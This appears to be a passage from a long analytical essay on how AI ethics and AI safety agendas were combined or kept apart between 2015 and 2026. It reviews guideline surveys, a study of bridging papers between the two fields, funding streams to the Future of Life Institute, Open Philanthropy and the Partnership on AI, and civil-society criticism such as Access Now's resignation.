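Schiff and his colleagues also kept only the latest version of each document from their period. This avoids counting the same text twice, but it leaves out anything the drafters removed from earlier versions. The choice affects two of the texts that combined the harms. For IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, they used the First Edition, which has no chapter on AGI. For the European guidelines, they used the final text, in which AGI had moved to a footnote.

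The effect on the average is tiny, however. Even if both texts were in the sample and the rule took the full two points from the topic each time, the total would fall by only 4 points, and the mean over 112 documents by less than 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. The rule therefore can't explain why the topic ranks so low, although it does hide how two important agendas narrowed.

### A review that missed the exceptions

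Hagendorff (2019) went much further in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, writing that none of the 21 guidelines he compared discussed existential threats or the possibility of a malevolent AGI. This is wrong, because his sample includes the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", as well as the OpenAI Charter, the Beijing principles and the 2016 IEEE draft, which has a chapter on superintelligence.

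Hagendorff's claim is partly right if read narrowly, because most of these authors feared a capable system with badly chosen goals, not a malevolent one, and the IEEE committee avoided the word "existential". But the Asilomar list uses that word, and Hagendorff's rule for counting topics doesn't support his claim either. He counted an issue if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, and he accepted brief mentions in very short guidelines. The Asilomar list has only 646 words by his count, so its brief mention should qualify, and the IEEE committee wrote seven pages on AGI.

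The design of his table may explain the mistake. It has rows for 22 issues, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers, but none for AGI or existential threats, so he had nowhere to mark which documents mentioned them.

The journal version, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), covers 22 guidelines and no longer contains the sentence about existential threats. Hagendorff now describes the omission of AGI as one "that can be justified" because the technology was "purely speculative". He added that a significant part of the AI community took the danger seriously, so guidelines could discuss it as a possible reason to prohibit some research. But he still referred to "the fact that artificial general intelligence is not discussed in the guidelines", so the published version only partly corrects the earlier claim. *Global AI Ethics Documents*, a 2022 literature review by Schiff,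 Laas and colleagues, still listed existential threats among the omissions that Hagendorff had identified.

### Five of the guidelines, scored

The scores below make the disagreement easier to see. They apply the 0–2 scale to five documents from Hagendorff's sample and cover only AGI and existential threats.

| Document | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 2 | Separate principles on existential risk and on superintelligence |
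| Ethically Aligned Design, version 1, 2016 | 2 | A chapter with background and recommendations |
| Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition, 2019 | 1 | No chapter; the acknowledgements name the missing one |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | 2 | A principle that names AGI and superintelligence |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | 0 | No mention of either |

The 1 for IEEE's First Edition is generous, since it rests on a note about a chapter that readers could not see. Google gets a 0 because the scoring rules require an explicit keyword or an unambiguous discussion, and the company only promised to design cautiously and follow best practice from AI safety research.

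Three of the five documents get the top score, so the claim that no guideline discussed the subject is wrong. The five are not a random sample, so their average can't be generalized to the other documents. The choice of version also affects the scores. A researcher who keeps only the latest edition would record IEEE's 1 and miss the 2 that an earlier edition received.

The scores also leave out how strongly a document words its position, so Beijing's mild encouragement of research gets the same 2 as Asilomar's firmer demand for planning against catastrophe. A topic's score also depends heavily on who was writing. On bias and fairness, Google would get a 2 for its objective on avoiding unfair bias, while the Asilomar list, which barely mentions fairness, would get a 1 at most.

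### What "safety" included

Broader reviews are even harder to use, because their categories mix different hazards. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 guidelines. According to a summary by Schiff and colleagues, it found that the guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm), responsibility and privacy. A hospital worried about a wrong diagnosis and an institute worried about human extinction can both endorse non-maleficence, so its popularity is not evidence that either worry was common.

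Fjeld and colleagues had the same difficulty when they mapped 36 prominent sets of principles in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Two of the eight themes they identified were "safety and security" and "human control of technology". Both could include an AI system that resists being switched off, but the first could equally include a stolen password, and the second a bank customer's right to have a person review a refused loan.

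In a table in his preprint, Hagendorff marked 15 of the 21 guidelines as covering "safety, cybersecurity". They included the OpenAI Charter, which is about AGI, but also Google's principles, the trade association's statement and the Partnership on AI's tenets, none of which mentions AGI. Used as a measure of concern about catastrophe, the count of 15 would therefore be far too high, although "safety" in OpenAI's case did mean more than avoiding ordinary product faults.

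In 2018 Zeng, Lu and Huangfu looked for keywords on ten themes in 27 sets of principles, treating AGI and superintelligence as one theme and safety as another. They recommended more attention to both. Separating the themes makes it possible to distinguish a document about reliable products from one about superintelligence, although keywords alone don't show whether the writers were worried about superintelligence or dismissive of it.

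Researchers use the word "safety" just as broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest of its eight groups was "noise and outliers", which covers systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest was "undesirable behavior". The two examples given for that group are a paper on machines that accept correction and one on what happens when a machine can change its own code. Both topics are among the classic questions about losing control of AI.

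Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. This is true of the papers they found, but their search method made that result likely. They looked for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" would pick up a lot of ordinary engineering. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people in the AI safety community discuss much of their work. The review is good evidence that a "safety" programme need not be about catastrophe, but it doesn't reliably show how much effort the community put into catastrophic risk.

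### Did researchers combine the two concerns?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how often researchers studied the two kinds of harm together, rather than just listing them in the same document. It drew on 3,555 papers available by July 2025. Of these, 1,775 were ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, which both began in 2018. AI safety had no equivalent conference, so the other 1,780 papers came from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier collection and from 35 prominent laboratories and researchers.

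Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it refers to it in passing, 3 if it discusses it substantively, and 4 if the relationship between the fields is its main subject. *Integration* measures how far a paper combines the two fields' ideas. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field's way of thinking or treats the other field only as an opponent, 2 if it borrows topics or techniques in passing, 3 if it argues that a problem belongs to both fields, and 4 if it builds a joint definition, method or proposal.

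Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations. They set aside 19 papers whose full text they could not find.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |

The disengagement group contains 95.4 per cent of the papers. Among the remaining 163, papers in the coexistence group connect the two sets of concerns without discussing the other field's arguments, and papers in the bridging group do both. Confrontational papers argue with the other field and reject its approach. One paper includes the objection that fears about losing control of AI depend on AI working better than deployed systems often do.

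About 1.5 per cent of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.3 per cent of safety papers. Safety papers more often placed the two concerns side by side (2.7 per cent compared with 1.4) or bridged them (2.1 compared with 1.2). Forty per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field at least once, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers, but most of these mentions were superficial.

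"Disengagement" is a harsh name for some of the papers it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the dispute, but a low score shows only that a paper doesn't discuss it. Someone who writes about mislabelled training images may have no reason to discuss loss of control or discrimination. A technical paper can help both communities without mentioning either, as the Partnership's SafeLife test was meant to do. The 95.4 per cent therefore measures how rarely the fields discussed each other, and much less reliably how often their work was useful to both.

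Roytburg and Miller's vocabulary study fits with this. They found terms from both fields in 9.5 per cent of conference papers, about twice the share of papers here that fell outside the disengaged group. The samples differ, but one would expect such a gap if borrowing a few words is easier than arguing with or building on another field's ideas.

### A language model as the judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to score the 3,536 papers rather than having people read them all. They chose it for its low cost and strong performance at sorting large collections. They used four-point scales so that the model could not default to a middle value in uncertain cases.

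They then scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group and a random 100 that it had placed inside. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The initial results were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, so the researchers and the model often disagreed about the papers that mattered most.

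For each disagreement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained outside the disengaged group. Rechecking difficult cases is sensible, since the model's explanation may well point to a passage that a tired reader missed. The lower figures are still the better guide to the reliability of the first pass, because the higher ones include scores changed after reading the model's explanations and so no longer measure independent agreement.

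The random check also does not rule out missed papers. Even if all 100 papers checked from the disengaged group were correctly placed, the usual statistical bound allows an error rate of about 3 per cent, or roughly 100 more papers among the 3,373. That could raise the number outside the group from 163 to more than 260. Disengagement would still be about 93 per cent, so the main finding is secure, but the sizes of the three small groups are uncertain.

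The study can't show what organisations did, because its data exclude meetings, hiring decisions and policy advice. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre might have published one paper on fairness and another on advanced AI, and both could count as disengaged even though the centre had deliberately supported both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding and the internal cultures of the two communities, which they thought might be the main causes of the confrontation. Most of the later papers in the sample appeared after 2020, so the percentages can't be used to judge the earlier combined agendas.

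### Where the fields met

Papers that engaged with the other field discussed values more often than those that didn't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31 per cent of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, which teaches a system what people want, was also much more common in both groups. Bridging papers typically used a method from AI safety to study an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Critics of this approach doubted that the values of people who disagree could be combined into a single target.

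Technical reliability was almost absent from these exchanges. About 20 per cent of disengaged papers addressed robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers did.

This is surprising because the 2015 research agenda had connected present and future problems through engineering, and Baum later expected the two communities to find common ground easily in technical research. Robustness work may still be common ground in that both communities can use it, but it seldom led researchers to argue for a connection between the fields. When researchers did address each other's concerns, they usually discussed the moral and political questions that the 2015 agenda had placed outside its four technical headings.

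There was a similar gap between mentioning discrimination and working on it. Discrimination came up as a risk in 42 to 50 per cent of the papers in the three small groups, compared with 35 per cent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 per cent included methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30 per cent of disengaged papers. These differences are too small to be conclusive in such small groups, but they are consistent with a familiar problem of combined agendas, in which people acknowledge the other side's concern and leave the work to somebody else.

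The language of safety papers has grown more like that of ethics papers over time, which could mean that the subjects are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also be because researchers increasingly use the same AI tools to help them write.

### Which harms came first

The principles of this period gave most attention to discrimination, privacy and opaque decisions. Hagendorff's published table gives these counts for 22 guidelines:

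| Issue | Guidelines that cover it |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness and discrimination | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Future of employment and workers' rights | 9 |
| Military use, misuse and an AI arms race | 8 |
| Hidden costs, such as data labelling and energy | 2 |

Everyday harms didn't all get equal attention. Fairness appeared in twice as many guidelines as employment did, and the guidelines hardly mentioned the low-paid people who label training data. The Partnership on AI gave more attention to work than most of these texts did, but its output was also mainly about AI already in use.

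The imbalance is even stronger in research. For Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study, one of the two labelled each paper with up to three specific risks, based on its title and abstract. They report 843 labels for bias in automated decisions and 15 for unemployment, lost jobs and widening wage gaps. Some severe risks were almost as rare, with 21 labels for the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and 20 for political destabilisation, including coups. Their scheme splits loss of control across several categories, so it has no single comparable figure.

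Schiff and colleagues found that governments stressed unemployment and economic growth, while companies gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies covered about 12 of the 25 topics, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for governments. Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages compared with 46 for NGOs, which may partly explain their narrower coverage.

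### Why those harms?

Drafters may have given AGI little space because they thought it too distant or too unlikely. The dismissive passages that Schiff and his colleagues found are direct evidence for this. But distance can't explain the whole pattern, because misinformation and psychological effects were also among the least-covered topics, and people were already arguing about both in connection with social media.

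Hagendorff's preferred explanation was that the most common issues were those for which engineers had a tool or expected to build one, such as a test for biased results or a method of protecting personal data. This explains the neglect of cultural and psychological harms better than distance does. It also fits company documents well, since a firm can announce a fairness tool without questioning its business. It fits government documents poorly, because governments wrote at length about unemployment, which no software can fix.

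He explained the silence on AGI separately, suggesting that most guidelines came from people trained in computer science and that "real" experts generally thought strong AI "rather absurd". The texts that did cover AGI count against this explanation. OpenAI built AI and devoted its whole charter to AGI, and many AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles. Whether people belonged to the AI safety community predicts what they wrote better than their academic discipline does.

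The scores offer little evidence that broad participation also favoured familiar harms, which a large group can agree on more easily. Across the 112 documents, more participation went with more topics, and the NGO and government texts that came from open processes were generally the broadest. This is only a correlation, and a process that adds many topics may still weaken the most disputed one, as when the European group kept its long-term heading but moved AGI into a footnote.

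Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations write about the problems they consider their responsibility, and this explanation fits most of the evidence. Governments are responsible for employment, companies answer to customers who may complain about bias or privacy, and NGOs monitor both governments and companies. Very few organisations in 2018 thought that preventing an AI catastrophe was their job. Those that did, such as OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, wrote about it prominently.

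These counts can't show that everyday harms took attention away from catastrophic risk, because we don't know what the same organisations would have done with a narrower agenda. Most had never planned to work on catastrophe. The IEEE drafts come closest to a test, but they don't settle the question either, because the association left out two other chapters along with the one on AGI.

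## Who paid, and which harms did the money go to?

Most of the large donors of 2015 to 2020 cared mainly about one of the two sets of harms, and most of their money went there, even when the recipient had both on its agenda. The main exceptions were the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many fields, and the technology companies that supported the Partnership on AI without choosing between its programmes. These were the main streams:

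| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | January 2015 | Research to keep AI beneficial |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.186 million | 2015 | More projects in the institute's first grant round |
| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million (about $15 million) | December 2015 | Opportunities and challenges to humanity from AI |
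| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million | 2016 | Aligning AI with human values |
| Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman, Knight Foundation and others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | January 2017 | AI in the public interest |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | 2017 | Reducing risks from advanced AI |
| Technology companies and foundations | Partnership on AI | $31.6 million (all income) | 2017–2020 | Mostly general support |
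| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | 2019 | Policy analysis on security and new technology, starting with AI |

The sums are hard to compare. For example, the Leverhulme grant had to last ten years, while the Partnership's figure is its total income over four years. The table also leaves out what companies spent on their own safety and ethics teams, which they did not publish.

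Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $92 million of the total, more than three times as much as the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. But 60 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money went to the Georgetown centre, and much of the centre's work was on computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China rather than extinction. Under the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board, so the money bought some influence over a leading developer as well as research.

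### The 2015 grants by subject

Musk's gift paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first grant round. This is the easiest funding stream to examine because the institute published every award. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million in total, and 37 teams received grants. Musk's money for the round was capped at $6 million, paid in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy read the applications, decided that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000.

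The Future of Life Institute gave the total as $7.1 million in its annual report, but as $6.5 million in its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 sums it listed add up to $6.70 million. The table below uses those sums and sorts the grants by main subject, judged from their titles and the project summaries in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Main subject | Grants | Sum | Share |
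|---|---|---|---|
| AI at or above human level: strategy, forecasts and control | 10 | $2,425,730 | 36.2% |
| Reliability, security and explanation | 9 | $1,560,394 | 23.3% |
| Teaching machines human goals, values or ethics | 8 | $1,414,689 | 21.1% |
| Law, weapons and research ethics | 4 | $558,892 | 8.3% |
| Financial markets and groups of interacting AI systems | 2 | $400,000 | 6.0% |
| Training in reasoning | 2 | $199,807 | 3.0% |
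| Jobs and work | 2 | $145,318 | 2.2% |
| Discrimination | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Some of the divisions between rows are debatable. Stuart Russell's project, the second largest, is in the row on human goals, but it was partly about machines that might one day reason better than people. Much of the first row's money came from a single award of $1.5 million for a strategy centre led by Bostrom. Without that award, the row's share would fall from 36 per cent of the total to 18 per cent of the remainder.

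Among the everyday harms, discrimination was not the main subject of any grant. Privacy was a side theme in two projects, one on coordinating many AI systems and the other on building moral judgement into machines. The two grants on work were small, and one concerned the distant future. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study which taxes and subsidies would work best during the transition to a "fully-automated economy", where the unemployed might eventually be a majority. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work.

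A broader count would include four more projects, on legal liability, a code of ethics for researchers, robots that explain their decisions, and trading programs that might set off a financial crisis. Including them would raise the share for everyday harms to about 12 per cent, which is still small given that half of the programme's founding document was about short-term questions.

The donors may not have been responsible for the gap on discrimination. The research priorities that the institute published with its call for proposals left out biased algorithms, so researchers who worked on bias had little reason to apply. Some may have applied and been rejected, but outsiders can't check because Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals.

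### What the second donor thought of the mixture

Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. But it welcomed the range of winning projects, including those on the economy and autonomous weapons, because it thought the field was too young for anyone to know which research would matter.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about some of the projects. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) listed four projects that staff thought especially likely to help the field grow and nine more that they might have funded themselves. Staff thought it unlikely that they would have directly funded the six projects on policy and strategy. They had low confidence in this judgement, which they made after a brief review. They named none of the six, so it is unclear whether Webb's study was among them.

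The review is modest evidence that money given to a shared fund can go to subjects the donor would not have chosen. But the staff thought some of the six would probably have gone ahead without the grant round, so the effect may have been small.

They also worried that some researchers might present work they would have done anyway as AI safety. This reverses the usual suspicion about combined agendas. Only eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, and most of the rest went to university researchers in ordinary computer science, law or economics. So in this round, existential-risk money mainly funded the wider research world.

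### Farquhar's estimate for AI safety

The best-known attempt to add up spending on AI safety in these years is by Sebastian Farquhar, who wrote it for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It appeared again as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). (AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, had itself received $49,310 in the 2015 round.) He estimated total spending for each year:

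| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the proportion from its list of projects. He tried to count money when organisations spent it, not when donors announced it, so he assumed that the 2015 grantees spent none of their grants that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later.

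The figures for companies are much rougher. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including computing. A researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to his spending estimate while doing similar work. Several people did move from nonprofits and universities to OpenAI and DeepMind in 2016, so part of the doubling that year reflects higher salaries.

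He left out everyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, along with people working on near-term AI policy. This was sensible because he wanted to know how one community set its priorities. But his $6.56 million therefore doesn't cover all research that made AI safer, and it is almost no guide to funding for work on everyday harms. His count of the 2015 grantees did include a little work on the economy, such as Webb's study, which he classed as AI strategy.

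Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate of funding for research on fairness, privacy and work. It would be harder because much of that research took place in law schools, social science departments and civil liberties groups that also worked on other subjects.

### The donors who paid for ethics

The largest single commitment to everyday harms in the table is the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists $10 million each from LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder; $5 million from the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts; and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta.

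Their stated concerns were accountability, fairness and a wider range of voices in the design of AI. Hoffman mentioned criminal justice, health care and education. Neither the donors nor the two host institutions mentioned superintelligence or extinction in the announcement.

The fund awarded its first $7.6 million later in 2017. Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million of it for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million. They included Access Now, the organisers of the research meetings on fairness in machine learning, and AI Now, which received money for research on bias and health care.

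One of the seven was the Leverhulme Centre, which an existential-risk group had helped to create. It is the clearest case in these figures of donors interested in rights and fairness funding an organisation with a combined agenda. But the centre received the money for legal and technical work on interpretability, because new European data protection rules were about to make that subject urgent. The money did not pay for the centre's work on catastrophic risk. The seven received about $240,000 on average, so the sum was also small beside the centre's main grant.

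Hoffman is an exception because he supported both a fund for AI ethics and, as one of OpenAI's first backers in 2015, a laboratory that set out to build AGI safely. The gifts went to separate recipients, and neither required anyone to combine the two subjects.

### Money without a label

The Partnership on AI took in more money than any other body in the table with a clearly combined agenda, and its accounts are the hardest to divide by type of harm. Its first funding was multi-year grants from its six founding companies. In *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership classes its main corporate income as charitable contributions for general running costs, which companies cannot reserve for a particular programme. This is meant to keep companies from influencing its research, although critics suspected that they did so anyway.

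Tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show how slowly the money turned into work:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million |

The Partnership still had net assets of $12 million at the end of 2020, so a shortage of cash can't explain why it did so little on catastrophic risk in these years. The time needed to hire people explains part of it, and the rest must be due to what its members and staff wanted to do.

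The accounts don't give spending by subject. American charities have to describe their three largest programmes on their tax return, but Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, has only one entry, $5.3 million for research, best practices and public education about AI in general.

Salaries give a rough idea of how much the Partnership spent on safety work. Eckersley and Wainwright, who wrote up the SafeLife experiments, earned about $388,000 between them in 2019, or 5 per cent of the Partnership's spending. That figure overstates SafeLife's staff cost, because Eckersley also directed all the Partnership's other research, but it leaves out other safety work, such as the guidance on publishing risky research.

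Foundations also contributed. An earlier list of funders from the Partnership on AI includes Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan, none of which was mainly concerned with existential risk. If any of their grants were unrestricted, some of the money may have helped pay for SafeLife, which is research that matters to people worried about loss of control. It is impossible to tell how much without knowing the terms and size of each grant.

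### Did combining the harms bring in wider money?

A common claim is that existential-risk groups took up everyday harms to reach donors who would not otherwise have funded them. The Leverhulme grant is the best evidence for this, because the trust was not an existential-risk donor and Bostrom's institute in Oxford took part in the new centre (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

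The public case for the grant was largely about the distant future. The University of Cambridge (2015) opened its announcement by saying that human-level AI might arrive this century and that machines might then become much more intelligent than people. Ó hÉigeartaigh also described the centre's subject as the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. The projects on fairness became prominent only later. So a general research charity seems to have paid for a centre on the long-term future of AI, which then used some of its freedom to study present harms. A broad remit may have made the application more attractive, but there is little sign that concern about bias won it the grant.

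Open Philanthropy, which gave the largest sums for work on advanced AI, also needed no such persuasion. It had made AI a priority because of catastrophic risk and said so in its grants to Berkeley and OpenAI. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as the Berkeley centre's other funders, so there too Leverhulme was the funder with wider interests, and its money went to a narrow agenda. On these figures, combining the harms brought existential-risk groups some extra money at most.

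### Did existential-risk donors crowd out everyday harms?

The opposite complaint is that money for extinction risk displaced money for people already harmed by AI. Crawford made a version of it in 2016, when she pointed to the millions of dollars going to existential risk. She had a point about the balance of funding at the time, since Musk's $10 million was the most visible gift in the field and hardly any of its first round of grants went to the harms she was writing about.

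The balance changed within a year. The first round of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund was $7.6 million, more than the 2015 round and more than Farquhar's estimate of all AI safety spending in 2016. The second comparison slightly overstates the fund's relative size, because Farquhar counted one year's spending and the fund's awards could run for longer. Money for ethics and money for safety were growing at the same time, which suggests that one was not simply replacing the other.

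Nobody can directly observe whether ethics would have grown even faster without the existential-risk donors, as a stronger version of the complaint would claim. It seems unlikely in Open Philanthropy's case, because AI was competing for funds with pandemics and other global catastrophic risks, which would probably have received the money instead. Musk's case is harder to judge, because he gave his money after seeing leading researchers sign a letter on robust and beneficial AI, and a letter that also covered bias might have led to a somewhat different programme.

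Displacement is more plausible within a single organisation, which has limited money and staff. But the institute's rejected applications are confidential and the Partnership's accounts have only that one programme entry, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The streams up to 2026

The two pools of money have since grown much larger but remain separate. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, roughly a hundred times the 2015 awards. Until then the institute had depended on a few donors and mostly unpaid staff. With that much money, it no longer needed an agenda that would appeal to other funders, and it spent some of the gift on fellowships on AI and existential safety.

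Open Philanthropy had given roughly $336 million to AI safety by 2023, about an eighth of all its grants. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Foundations concerned with society made their largest joint commitment a month earlier. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, an initiative whose subjects include democracy, education and work. That is more than eighteen times the size of the 2017 fund. Omidyar Network was a leading donor to both.

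The Partnership on AI now receives money from this second pool. Ford has given it $550,000 since 2023 for a programme on openness and transparency (Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*), and MacArthur granted it $750,000 in 2025 (MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*). In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced another $500,000 from Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants. The Partnership ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell to $6.6 million before its income recovered to $9.0 million in 2024. The Partnership, which had both sets of harms on its agenda, thus had about as much income as in its early years, while donors focused on one set or the other had hundreds of millions to give.

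## Did combining the harms make these groups more credible or less?

The effect on credibility depended on the audience. Including everyday topics probably made AI researchers more willing to sign texts that also mentioned superintelligence, but mentioning superintelligence put off some AI ethics specialists. Civil society groups complained mostly about the power of technology companies rather than the range of harms on an agenda. Few government documents treated catastrophic risk as a serious concern until 2023, when leaders cited a one-sentence extinction warning in their speeches. Experiments have found no consistent sign that such warnings make the public care less about present harms.

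### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

When the digital-rights group Access Now announced it was joining the Partnership, it hoped to help create ways to hold AI developers accountable for harm to human rights. It warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and had to lead to binding safeguards. It resigned from the Partnership about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. The partners also disagreed so deeply that their joint work was of little use to an organisation that wanted red lines. Access Now was campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance. It had concluded that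 the Partnership would never support such a ban.

The Partnership had published a guide to facial recognition without taking a position on whether anyone should use it. VentureBeat pointed out that two of its founding members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while three other members, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans. More than half of the members were by then nonprofits, civic groups or human rights organisations, but the members still did not reach a common position on the technology.

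Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had only been running programmes for two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. She would not name the companies that had joined its work on fairness. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

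Her point about time is reasonable for company habits, but it doesn't answer the complaint about bans, since two more years of discussion would not have changed what Amazon and Microsoft sold. Both companies did suspend sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, during mass protests across the United States, but public pressure seems a likelier cause than the Partnership.

Access Now's resignation is evidence that a broad membership limits what an organisation can demand. An organisation that wants to keep both companies and campaigners will avoid demands that one side cannot accept, and a partner who wanted to ban the development of superintelligence would have met the same obstacle. The resignation is not evidence that catastrophic risk damaged the Partnership's credibility, because Access Now did not mention AGI, extinction or long-term risk in its letter. Access Now also did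 not represent all of civil society, since the three organisations that had backed bans on facial recognition were still members.

### Ethics washing

A harsher criticism was that companies used bodies like the Partnership to ward off regulation. Hagendorff called the Partnership "exemplary" of this, because a company can point to its membership whenever someone proposes binding rules. But he gave no example of a company doing so.

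Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership, under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (Ochigame, 2019) describes how the Partnership's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a statement on a Californian bill. The bill would end cash bail but make more use of risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues thought that courts should not use such scores at all. They objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and one of them wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI".

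The staff then added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and noted that it was easy to make, because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold the tools. He and his colleagues urged Ito to leave. Ito stayed, but complained privately to a hedge-fund manager that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both maintained that they had started with better intentions.

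Ochigame was not a neutral witness. He volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, and he left the lab immediately after Ito apologised for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But the emails he quotes from the time support his claim that several people inside a member organisation saw the problem as he did.

He argues more broadly that companies will accept no law, or a law that requires technical adjustments, but resist laws that ban a product. Four American cities had banned facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft was lobbying, most notably in Washington state, for milder rules such as tests for bias. On this view, talk of fairness helps companies by shifting the debate from whether to use a product to how to improve it.

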